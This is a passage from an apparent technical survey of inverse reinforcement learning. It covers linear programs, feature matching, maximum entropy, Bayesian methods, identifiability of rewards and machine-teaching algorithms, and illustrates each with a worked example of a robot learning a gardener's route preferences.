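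The inequalities do not even guarantee that walking has a negative weight. Route A is the longest of the three, so a gardener who enjoys walking and does not mind mud or flowers would take it too. The main algorithms for linear rewards differ mostly in how they choose among the weights that fit the demonstration. They all take the layout of the garden and the list of features as given. They also treat the walk as ordinary behaviour, although a gardener who knows the robot is watching may walk differently.

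### Ng and Russell's linear program

The first method in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* needs the teacher's complete policy, meaning the action the teacher would take in every state. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P₁ the table of probabilities of moving between states when the teacher acts, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

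(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The vector (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the teacher keeps acting as demonstrated. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the teacher's action as under any other action. Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one linear inequality in the rewards.

Many rewards satisfy all of these, so, as The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell look for the one that puts the widest gap between the teacher's action and the next best action, with a cap on the size of any reward. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, finds the answer quickly. When the learner has only sample demonstrations, it starts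 with a random policy and finds the feature weights that most favour the teacher's policy over that one. It then works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies compared with the teacher's, and repeats.

Suppose the robot applies the widest-gap rule to one walk along A and keeps each weight between −1 and 1. It gets the weights (−1, −1, +1), which give A a score of 6 and the other two routes a score of 1 each. The robot concludes that the gardener likes walking, because A differs from the other routes most in length. If the designer forbids positive weights, the rule sets the penalty for a minute to zero. In both cases, the robot takes the dry six-minute path in the second garden and loses 2 in reward.

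The rule breaks a tie by assuming that preferences are as clear-cut as possible, but people's seldom are. The real gardener prefers A by a margin of only 1, with weights as large as 5. The rule can also fail when the gardener makes mistakes. If the gardener takes A one day and C the next, no weights can score each walk above the other, so there is no gap to widen.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng aim to reproduce the teacher's performance without necessarily finding the weights. They look for a policy with the teacher's feature counts, μ_E, which is as good as the teacher's under any weights. A near match is nearly as good. If w* has length at most 1 and the feature counts are within a distance ε of each other, then

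|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖·‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Their algorithm estimates μ_E by averaging the feature counts of the demonstrations. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

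The output is a list of policies. The designer can watch them and pick one, or the robot can choose among them at random, using the probabilities that bring its average feature counts closest to the teacher's.

In the garden, the robot might start with route B, whose features are (2, 0, 3). The gardener's are (0, 0, 6). The weights that best separate these two feature vectors point in the direction of the gardener's minus the robot's, (−2, 0, 3). With these weights, route A scores 18, C scores 6 and B scores 5, so the robot switches to A, matches the gardener exactly and stops. It has zero regret in this garden, but its weights again give each minute of walking a positive value. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that the guarantee covers only performance. A robot that used these weights in the second garden would choose the longer path and lose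 2.

The guarantee comes with a bound on the number of demonstrations. With k features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner comes within ε of the teacher's value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations n satisfies

n ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded samples is likely to be from the true average. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each feature count and require all k estimates to be accurate at once. The number of states does not appear in the bound, so a huge garden with three features needs no more demonstrations than a small one. Halving the error tolerance ε quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

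For three features, γ = 0.9, an ε of one tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence, the bound is 2,873 demonstrations. For 64 features, it is about 100,000. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer demonstrations can be enough. In Abbeel and Ng's test on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. The learner needed even fewer when the researchers specified which features had non-zero weights.

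In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, as judged by eye. The weights it inferred mostly made sense. For the "nice" style, collisions had the largest penalty and the right lane the largest reward. But the weights for the middle and left lanes were almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077), although the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left.

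A learner that matches feature counts also matches the teacher's mistakes. In the home garden, only the gardener's own mixture of routes has the same feature counts, so at β = 1 the robot would lose 0.42 per trip on average, just as the gardener does.

In other gardens, many mixtures of routes match the gardener's average. Suppose the only routes are A, B and D, and D's one metre of mud and 4.5 minutes of walking are halfway between the figures for A and B. If the gardener walks A one day and B the next, the robot could match the average by alternating between A and B or by always taking D. Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer either.

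### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the matching mixtures by taking the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that commits itself least to any particular path. With routes A, B and D, that means taking each a third of the time. When actions have certain outcomes, this principle leads to a formula for the probability of a whole path ζ:

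P(ζ | w) = exp(w·φ(ζ)) / Z(w)

The exponential choice rule with β = 1, applied to complete paths, gives each path probability exp(w·φ)/Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all paths. The weights that make the demonstrations most probable also give the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the teacher's feature counts.

The learner can find those weights by climbing the log-likelihood. For one demonstration, log P(ζ | w) = w·φ(ζ) − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average feature count the model predicts. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

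∇L(w) = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the gardener meets less mud than the current weights predict, the learner increases the penalty for mud. It stops when the predicted counts match the gardener's. To compute the predicted counts without listing every path, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often each state comes up.

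Suppose the gardener with β = 1 makes 100 trips, taking A 58 times and B and C 21 times each. The ratio of 58 to 21 implies a reward difference of log(58/21) = 1.02 between A and each of the others:

2m − 3t = 1.02
f − 4t = 1.02

If the robot knows that a minute costs 1, it infers m = 2.01 and f = 5.02, almost exactly the gardener's costs. A perfectly reliable gardener could not have revealed this much in the same garden, because 100 walks along A give the same two inequalities as one walk. The careless gardener's errors show how strong the preferences are, provided the robot knows how careless the gardener is.

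If the penalty per minute isn't fixed, the possible weights form a line, as they did with relative ratings, and the robot's answer depends on its starting weights. If every weight starts at zero, following the gradient gives a penalty of 0.13 for mud, a penalty of 0.01 for a flower bed, and a reward of 0.25 for each minute of walking. Those weights predict the 100 trips perfectly. The method also fails when the teacher never errs. After a single walk along A, larger weights always make that walk more probable, so the weights grow without limit unless the designer penalizes large weights.

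Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The researchers trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403.

| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
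|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, like Ng and Russell's method, looks for weights that make the demonstrations clearly better than the alternatives. In a test of how well the weights predicted drivers' routes, the maximum entropy model did best, but its lead over the junction model was small. The test could not check the weights themselves, because nobody knew the drivers' true weights.

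The difference between the last two models matters more for inference than it appears to from the table. Suppose the garden gate opens onto a gravel path (route A) and a lawn, where routes B and C later split. A model of whole routes compares all three and gives A a probability of 58%. A model that applies the exponential rule at each fork first compares the gravel with the best route across the lawn, and gives A 73%. A robot with the second model would infer from the same 100 trips that the penalty for a metre of mud is 1.66, not 2.01. The robot cannot tell from the trips alone which model fits the gardener.

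### When outcomes depend on luck

The formula for whole paths works only if the outcome of each action is certain. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe an agent that can reach a goal worth 1 by a slow, safe path or try a shortcut with a 50% chance of reaching the goal and a 50% chance of ending in a state worth −100. If the learner multiplies the path formula by the probabilities of the outcomes, it treats the lucky shortcut as something the agent could choose, with a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. If later rewards are discounted enough, the learner predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. For the same reason, this learner can infer very little about how bad the −100 state is from seeing someone avoid the shortcut.

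Maximum causal entropy corrects this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it acts. Values then follow a softened version of ordinary planning:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]
V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The gradient is still the observed minus the expected feature counts. Gleave and Toyer also show that the likelihood version extends to nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, although the feature-matching argument no longer supports it. Researchers have used this version to learn rewards from the pixels of grid worlds and, with further approximations, for simulated robot control.

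New work builds most clearly on this branch of the family. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole. Among the policies that match the expert's long-run feature averages, the method selects the one with the highest causal entropy, so it keeps Abbeel and Ng's matching condition as a constraint.

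### Keeping a range of answers

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical demonstration contains too little information to justify a single reward. Their learner takes a prior over rewards and a list of observed states and actions, and returns a probability distribution. The probability of the observations O under a reward R is

P(O | R) ∝ exp(α · Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R))

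Here Q* is the value of an action if the teacher behaves optimally afterwards, and α has the same role as β. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior.

The prior can express what the designer already knows. A designer who is sure that nobody enjoys carrying tools can rule out every weight that rewards extra minutes. When most states probably have no reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. When a few states are goals, they suggest a prior that favours both extremes. They prove that Ng and Russell's method for a complete, optimal policy amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier IRL algorithms can also be described as picking the most probable reward, with the preference each one adds to break ties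 acting as the prior.

The robot can act by optimizing the average reward over the distribution, without choosing a single candidate. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over all the candidates equals its value under the average reward. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore has the lowest expected regret, if the prior and the model of the teacher are right.

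That condition matters when demonstrations are few. Suppose the robot knows that a minute costs 1 and considers every cost from 0 to 10 equally likely for mud and for flower beds. After a perfectly reliable gardener walks along A, the average costs are 5.75 for mud and 7 for a flower bed. In the second garden, mud is worth avoiding only if it costs more than 4, so the robot takes a detour the gardener would not have taken. The walk gives no evidence about where the prior should stop, yet with a prior that stopped at 6, the average cost of mud would have been 3.75 and the robot would have chosen correctly.

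Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated teachers, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and lost less value. Its main weakness is the computation needed to work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, saves time by making small changes to the reward and replanning only when the best policy changes. Even so, Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation in each step by sampling action values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than the reverse. The new sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and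 handles continuous states.

*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) uses a similar model of the teacher but drops the prior and looks for one set of weights. Given the demonstrations and features, the algorithm applies the exponential rule to each action and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. Ordinary planning uses the value of the best action, which makes the likelihood hard to differentiate, so Vroman replaces that maximum with an average that counts better actions more heavily.

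In Vroman's example, a teacher crosses a five-by-five grid by one of many equally short paths and avoids the puddles. From this path, the algorithm gives the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than dry ground. It infers a dislike of puddles because a teacher who did not mind them would probably have stepped in one. If every short path had been dry, the algorithm could have inferred little about puddles from the demonstration. Vroman leaves open whether the planning step always converges for tasks with no fixed end. The method can also sort demonstrations from several people into groups with different rewards, such as those from two gardeners when only one minds mud.

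### What happens when β is wrong

Vroman sets β to 0.75, and the maximum entropy formula in effect sets it to 1. The gardener's 100 trips show the effect of a wrong value. The gardener's true β is 1, and the robot again knows that each minute lowers the reward by 1.

| β the robot assumes | Inferred cost of a metre of mud | Inferred cost of a flower bed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
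| 5 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

A robot that assumes a very careless gardener has to infer strong preferences to explain why the gardener chose A 58% of the time. It therefore overestimates both penalties, and in the second garden it takes the long detour and loses 2. A robot that assumes a careful gardener explains the many trips along B and C by inferring that the routes are almost equally good. It would cross a flower bed to save four and a half minutes, losing 0.5. The estimated penalties grow without limit as the assumed β shrinks towards zero, and as β grows they approach 1.5 and 4, the values at which the gardener would be indifferent.

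These are single best estimates, so they don't show the main danger of a high β, which is overconfidence. With β set to 5, one walk through the mud made the robot almost certain of the wrong weights. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that when the teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In its simulations, which included demonstrations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and a fitted value worked better than a default of 1, especially for noisy teachers. The paper therefore treats a low β as the safer guess. In the garden, however, a low guess also has a drawback when one of the costs is already known.

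The robot can estimate β from choices whose rewards it knows. Two dry paths that differ only in length would be enough. If one path takes a minute longer and the gardener chooses it 27% of the time, β is 1.

Some teachers do not fit the exponential rule at any β. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed the exponential rule with β = 10. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases did, and some biases made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away to notice. The learner assumes the person considered both and concludes that the top reward cannot be much larger.

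Using a single β also assumes that every choice is equally reliable and that the teacher is equally likely to notice every feature. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the exponential rule but lets β vary from one judgement to the next, lowering it when bias makes the answer less trustworthy. It applies this to people's comparisons of language-model outputs and suggests that the same approach could work for demonstrations. For the gardener, that would mean giving less weight to a walk taken in a hurry or in the dark.

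## What demonstrations leave open, and how many are needed

Even if the gardener showed the robot the best action in every part of the garden, many reward functions would still fit those demonstrations. The robot cannot use more walks along the same routes to tell these functions apart, but it can sometimes use walks in a different garden.

### Changes that behaviour cannot show

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which never alters a perfectly reliable gardener's choice.

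A less obvious change is potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on where the agent is and where it goes next:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can take any value at each state, except that it must be zero at final states. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for stepping onto the lawn and a penalty of 3 for stepping off it. Routes B and C each gain 3 and then lose 3, so the gardener's choice stays the same. In general, the added terms cancel along any path, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from the starting state s₀.

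When an action has several possible outcomes, only the average reward over them affects behaviour. If a stepping stone is slippery half the time, a penalty of 2 for slipping has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for every step onto the stone. Rewards in places nobody can reach have no effect.

Optimal behaviour also hides how much worse the rejected actions are. Skalse and colleagues prove that a new reward keeps the same optimal actions exactly when there is a value function Ψ for which

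E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the actions that were already optimal

The left side can be less than the right by any amount, so the penalty for a flower bed could be 4.1 minutes or 400. If the robot sees only walks and not the whole policy, it also learns very little about places the gardener never visits, only that their rewards are too low to make going there the best choice.

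If the robot knows β, the mistakes of a teacher who follows the exponential choice rule reveal both the scale and the cost of rejected actions. They do not reveal potential shaping. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that for any noisy policy π, and any value function V one cares to choose, exactly one reward fits both:

R(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

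Demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, because the policy contains fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other 10 unknowns are the values of the states. Without them, the robot cannot tell whether the gardener likes a place for itself or for where it leads.

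Cao and colleagues also show that if two teachers share a reward but discount the future at different rates, or act in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. A shaping term that leaves the policy unchanged at one discount rate usually changes it at another. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an exception, in which the reward stays ambiguous because shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the idea of watching several experts who share a reward.

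A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the reward stays the same over time and the robot knows what the final state is worth, changes in the gardener's choices as time runs out help the robot separate immediate from future reward. For tasks without randomness, Cao and colleagues show that it is sufficient for the agent to be able to stay where it starts and reach every state within d steps, with the deadline at least d + 1 steps away.

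These results assume perfect knowledge of the policies. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

### What linear features rule out

Most of this freedom comes from letting every state have its own reward. A linear reward with three known features has only three unknowns, so demonstrations leave much less of it undetermined.

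| Change to the reward | Perfectly reliable teacher | Noisy teacher, β known | If the reward is linear in known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | Hidden | Visible | Still possible |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Possible only if a change of weights has the same effect |
| Move reward between chance outcomes | Hidden | Hidden | Impossible if features depend only on state and action |
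| Change it in unreachable places | Hidden | Hidden | Impossible for features whose weights are known from elsewhere |
| Make rejected actions worse | Hidden | Visible | Still possible, within the inequalities |

In the home garden, one form of potential shaping is still possible. It lowers the cost of a metre of mud by 1.5, a flower bed by 4 and a minute by 1. Route A gains 6 from its six minutes, B gains 3 from mud and 3 from time, and C gains 4 from the flower bed and 2 from time. Because every route gains 6, even a careless gardener would choose each one as often as before. The true costs (2, 5, 1) become (0.5, 1, 0), which are the costs the robot inferred when it mistook relative ratings for rewards.

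A weight also stays unknown if the gardener never has a choice about its feature. If every route crossed exactly one flower bed, no walk would give any evidence about the weight on flower beds.

Knowing the features also prevents an extreme failure. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend freely on the next state, and a new environment in which some actions have different effects. They prove that a reward can fit all the data from the old environment and still give those actions any expected reward in the new one. If the robot knows that the gardener's reward depends only on mud, flower beds and minutes, its errors are more limited, though it can still misjudge how those features affect the reward where the demonstrations leave this open.

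The trouble starts when the robot moves, because in the garden where it learned, any reward with the same optimal policies is good enough.

### The price of a flower bed

Suppose a robot has seen a perfectly reliable gardener walk along A at home and has settled on a penalty of 4.2 minutes for a flower bed. This estimate is fully consistent with the walk, which implies only that f ≥ 4t.

In a neighbouring garden, one route crosses a flower bed and takes 2 minutes, and the other is a dry detour of 6.5 minutes. The robot estimates the total penalty for the flower bed route as 4.2 + 2 = 6.2, which is less than 6.5, so it crosses the bed. The gardener's penalty for that route is 7, so the robot does 0.5 worse than if it had taken the detour.

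One walk in the neighbouring garden prevents this. When the gardener takes the detour there, the robot learns that 6.5t ≤ f + 2t, which raises the lower bound on a flower bed to 4.5 minutes. The robot gets an upper bound only if the gardener crosses a bed, which would happen if the detour took 7.5 minutes. The robot would then learn that f ≤ 5.5t.

### Unlimited feedback in one environment

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for linear rewards in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Their theorem covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Each shows the learner that one course of action is at least as good as another, which gives an inequality w·Δ ≥ 0, where Δ is the difference between the two courses' features.

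The theorem depends on the span of these differences, meaning everything that can be made by scaling and adding them. If a second environment has a difference outside the first environment's span, then some wrong weights agree with all possible feedback in the first environment but disagree with feedback from the second.

The proof constructs a set of incorrect weights by adding a multiple of a vector u to the true weights. Some difference in the second environment lies outside the span of the first environment's differences, and u is the part of it at right angles to that span. Adding any multiple of u changes no inequality in the first environment, because u·Δ = 0 for every difference Δ there. In the second environment, a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a preference.

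In the home garden, the differences are A − B = (−2, 0, 3) and A − C = (0, −1, 4). They span a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and u = (1.5, 4, 1), the shaping that added 6 to every route, is at right angles to that plane. In the second garden, with its muddy two-minute path and dry six-minute path, the difference (dry minus muddy) is Δ = (−1, 0, 4). Here u·Δ = 2.5, so adding u changes how the two paths compare. The gardener prefers the muddy path by 2, and adding more than 0.8 of u to the weights reverses that preference. Seeing the gardener take the muddy path therefore rules out all the weights that reverse it.

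The theorem guarantees that harmful weights exist, but they may be far from the true ones. Multiples of u below 0.8 would do no harm in the second garden either. A full span is also not enough to determine the weights. The home garden and the second garden together span all three dimensions, but their demonstrations put no upper limit on the penalty for a flower bed. The theorem does not apply to ratings with a known zero, because they are not comparisons. The gardener's rating of −6 for route A determines the penalty for a minute from the home garden alone.

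Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small grids with two kinds of cell and computed the feasible set of weights for each after all optimal demonstrations. This set ranged from a thin wedge to a large region, depending on the layout.

### Choosing where to teach

Larian and colleagues turn this into a method for a teacher who knows the true weights and has a collection of training environments. It first lists every distinct inequality that feedback in any of them could produce. It then works in two stages:

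1. Pick the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet on offer, and repeat until the chosen environments offer them all.
2. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeat until none is missing.

They evaluated the method, called HSCOT, on two families of 50 simulated environments, holding out 10 from each family for testing. One family consisted of six-by-six grids. In the other, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the reward depended on distance to the goal, contact with lava, closeness to lava and the number of steps. They compared HSCOT with a teacher who gave the same amount of feedback but drew it at random from the training environments.

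With demonstrations alone, the learner taught by HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out grids and almost none on the held-out lava worlds. Random teaching left regret in both. HSCOT's demonstrations supplied every inequality on the list, while random demonstrations supplied only a small fraction. HSCOT also used fewer environments than random teaching, averaging 4.3 against 5.2 for the grids and 5.5 against 7.1 for the lava worlds.

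Variety alone does not seem to have been enough, since the random teacher visited more environments but taught less. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing environments from the effect of choosing demonstrations within them, and it has no condition with all the teaching in one environment. The simulated teacher also made no mistakes.

A complete list covers only the training environments. If the gardener's collection contained only the home garden, the second garden and the one with the 6.5-minute detour, HSCOT would cover every inequality from those gardens and still leave the flower bed without an upper bound.

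### The smallest set of demonstrations

HSCOT extends earlier work on machine teaching, the study of how to find the smallest set of examples that teaches a given learner a given thing. The number of examples needed depends heavily on who picks them. Suppose the robot knows that avoiding a flower bed is worth a detour of somewhere between 0 and 12 minutes, and has to narrow this range to an interval one minute wide. Each demonstration takes place in a garden with one route through a flower bed and a dry detour that takes some number of extra minutes.

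| Who picks the gardens | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| A gardener who knows the cost is 5 | 2 |
| A robot that halves the interval each time | 4 |
| Chance, with detours of 0 to 12 extra minutes | about 23, on average |

The gardener needs only two demonstrations, one with a detour of 4.5 extra minutes, which is worth taking, and one with a detour of 5.5, which is not. Ten times the precision would still take only two demonstrations if the gardener chose them. It would take three or four more than before if the robot chose them, and about ten times as many as before if they were chosen at random.

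Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to whole policies. They start from the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, which is the set of all weights that make it optimal. For a linear reward, Ng and Russell's inequalities take this form for each state s, optimal action a and alternative b:

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the list of feature counts from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. After seeing the right action in every state, the robot would know that the reward function is in this class. A single demonstration supplies the inequalities only for the states it passes through.

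Their example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent has to reach the top left cell, and the cell beside it in the top row is grey. With γ = 0.9, the policy that always walks around the grey cell is optimal exactly when white cells have a negative or zero weight and the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner shows both conditions, because the agent takes a path two steps longer to avoid the grey cell. Another demonstration of the same policy shows only that grey is no better than white.

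Any weights in the class give the learner an optimal policy, apart from degenerate ones that reward every state equally. The teacher therefore needs demonstrations that together supply all the inequalities defining the class. Choosing them is a set cover problem, which Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), solves approximately. SCOT computes the inequalities, uses linear programming to discard those that follow from the others, and generates a demonstration from each possible starting state. Then it repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities.

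Brown and Niekum describe the result as within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best. In the standard theory of greedy selection, that figure applies to how much a fixed number of picks covers. Covering everything can take more picks than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

They compared SCOT with an earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, which adds demonstrations that shrink the volume of the feasible set and estimates that volume by random sampling. They tested both methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, and each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

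| Method | Demonstrations | Average loss in value | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

SCOT takes less computing time than the earlier volume method but gives more demonstrations, because the volume method stops before the learner knows enough. When the teacher shows two equally good actions in a state, the weights must lie on a flat surface. That surface has no volume, so the method stops as if nothing remained to teach. SCOT's demonstrations are still few relative to the size of the grid, since 17 actions taught the learner what to do in almost all of the 81 cells.

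SCOT's guarantee holds for learners that treat each demonstrated action as at least as good as its alternatives, which several Bayesian and maximum likelihood methods do when they assume an error-free teacher. Other learners may not benefit. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) leaves SCOT out of its driving experiments because earlier work had found it no better there than random demonstrations. SCOT also chooses all its demonstrations in advance, so it cannot adjust them when a learner is slow to learn something.

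### Teaching that responds to the learner

In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), the teacher can watch the learner between demonstrations. The learner uses maximum causal entropy and takes one small gradient step after each demonstration.

An "omniscient" teacher knows this rule and the learner's current weights, and picks the demonstration that will bring those weights closest to a target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the teacher's value then grows only with log(1/ε). Halving the error therefore adds a fixed number of demonstrations, whereas it quadruples Abbeel and Ng's bound for unselected demonstrations.

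The proof needs two strong conditions. The teacher must know target weights that make the learner perform almost as well as the teacher, and at every step there must be a real demonstration that pushes the learner's weights in nearly the right direction. The second condition fails in the home garden because a reliable gardener can demonstrate only route A.

A second, "blackbox" teacher does not know how the learner works. It periodically tests the learner and gives demonstrations where the learner's behaviour earns the least true reward relative to the teacher's. For example, a gardener who saw the robot trample a flower bed in the neighbouring garden would demonstrate the detour there.

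Kamalaruban and colleagues tried both teachers in a driving simulator with eight types of road. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and had to learn to keep off grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a lane reserved for shared cars. It learned much faster from either teacher than from random demonstrations. On the road with the reserved lane, the blackbox teacher reduced the loss in reward even faster than the omniscient one, because it concentrated on the roads where the learner was losing the most reward.

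The same strategy failed when the learner could not represent the reward. In another test, the teacher's reward favored the reserved lane except when police were present, which no weighted sum of the learner's features could express. The blackbox teacher kept demonstrating the one road the learner could never master, and the learner did worse overall than with random teaching.

Both teachers need information that a person may not have. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) points out that the omniscient teacher must know the learner's exact update rule, and the blackbox teacher needs access to the true reward function. In the 2023 work on limited feedback, the teacher doesn't need to observe the learner fully. It asks the learner to act in a few chosen states and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the learner currently believes.

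### How much data the feasible set needs

So far the robot has had a map of the garden. A separate line of theory covers how much data a learner needs when it must also learn what its actions do, and when it must find the whole feasible set of rewards instead of just one.

Work by Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and by David Lindner and colleagues in 2022 gave the feasible set an explicit form. For a task that lasts a fixed number of steps, a reward belongs to the set exactly when one can write it as

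R(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − (a penalty of zero or more, if the teacher never takes a in s)

The rewards and values may differ from step to step. The first two terms represent the freedom that potential shaping allows, and the penalty is how much worse the rejected actions are, which is unknown.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how many samples it takes to estimate this set. Their learner has generous access: it can name any state, see what the teacher does there, and try any action to see a random outcome. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small when every reward in each set has a close neighbour in the other. For S states, A actions, H steps, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

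(H³SA/ε²)·(S + log(1/δ))

samples in the worst case. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For large S, doubling the number of states quadruples the requirement.

Most of these queries are needed because the learner does not know the environment. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, one query reveals it, but estimating the probability of every outcome takes many. An earlier paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also covers learners that estimate transition probabilities from observed trajectories. It gives a lower bound of order n log n samples for n states.

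Restricting the rewards does not always make the problem easier. Metelli and colleagues show that if rewards may depend only on the state, a tiny error about the environment can change the feasible set completely. Suppose one gate leads to the rose path exactly half the time and another leads there slightly more often, and the gardener picks the second. The robot should infer that the gardener likes the rose path. But if it estimates that the second gate leads there slightly less than half the time, it infers the opposite.

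Large environments are a more basic obstacle. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove that without further assumptions no learner can estimate the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features. They therefore turn to the easier problem of estimating how far the teacher's behaviour falls short of the best possible under a given candidate reward. A shortfall of zero means the candidate belongs to the feasible set.

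For the robot that assigns a flower bed a penalty of 4.2, the shortfall is zero at home, where route A is still best. In the garden with the 6.5-minute detour, the robot's weights give the gardener's choice a total penalty of 6.5 and the alternative 6.2, so the shortfall is 0.3. This small shortfall shows that the candidate is nearly right, whereas the feasible set would only exclude it.

| Result | What the learner can query | Samples needed, up to logarithmic factors |
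|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, feasible set | Environment and teacher, in any state | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
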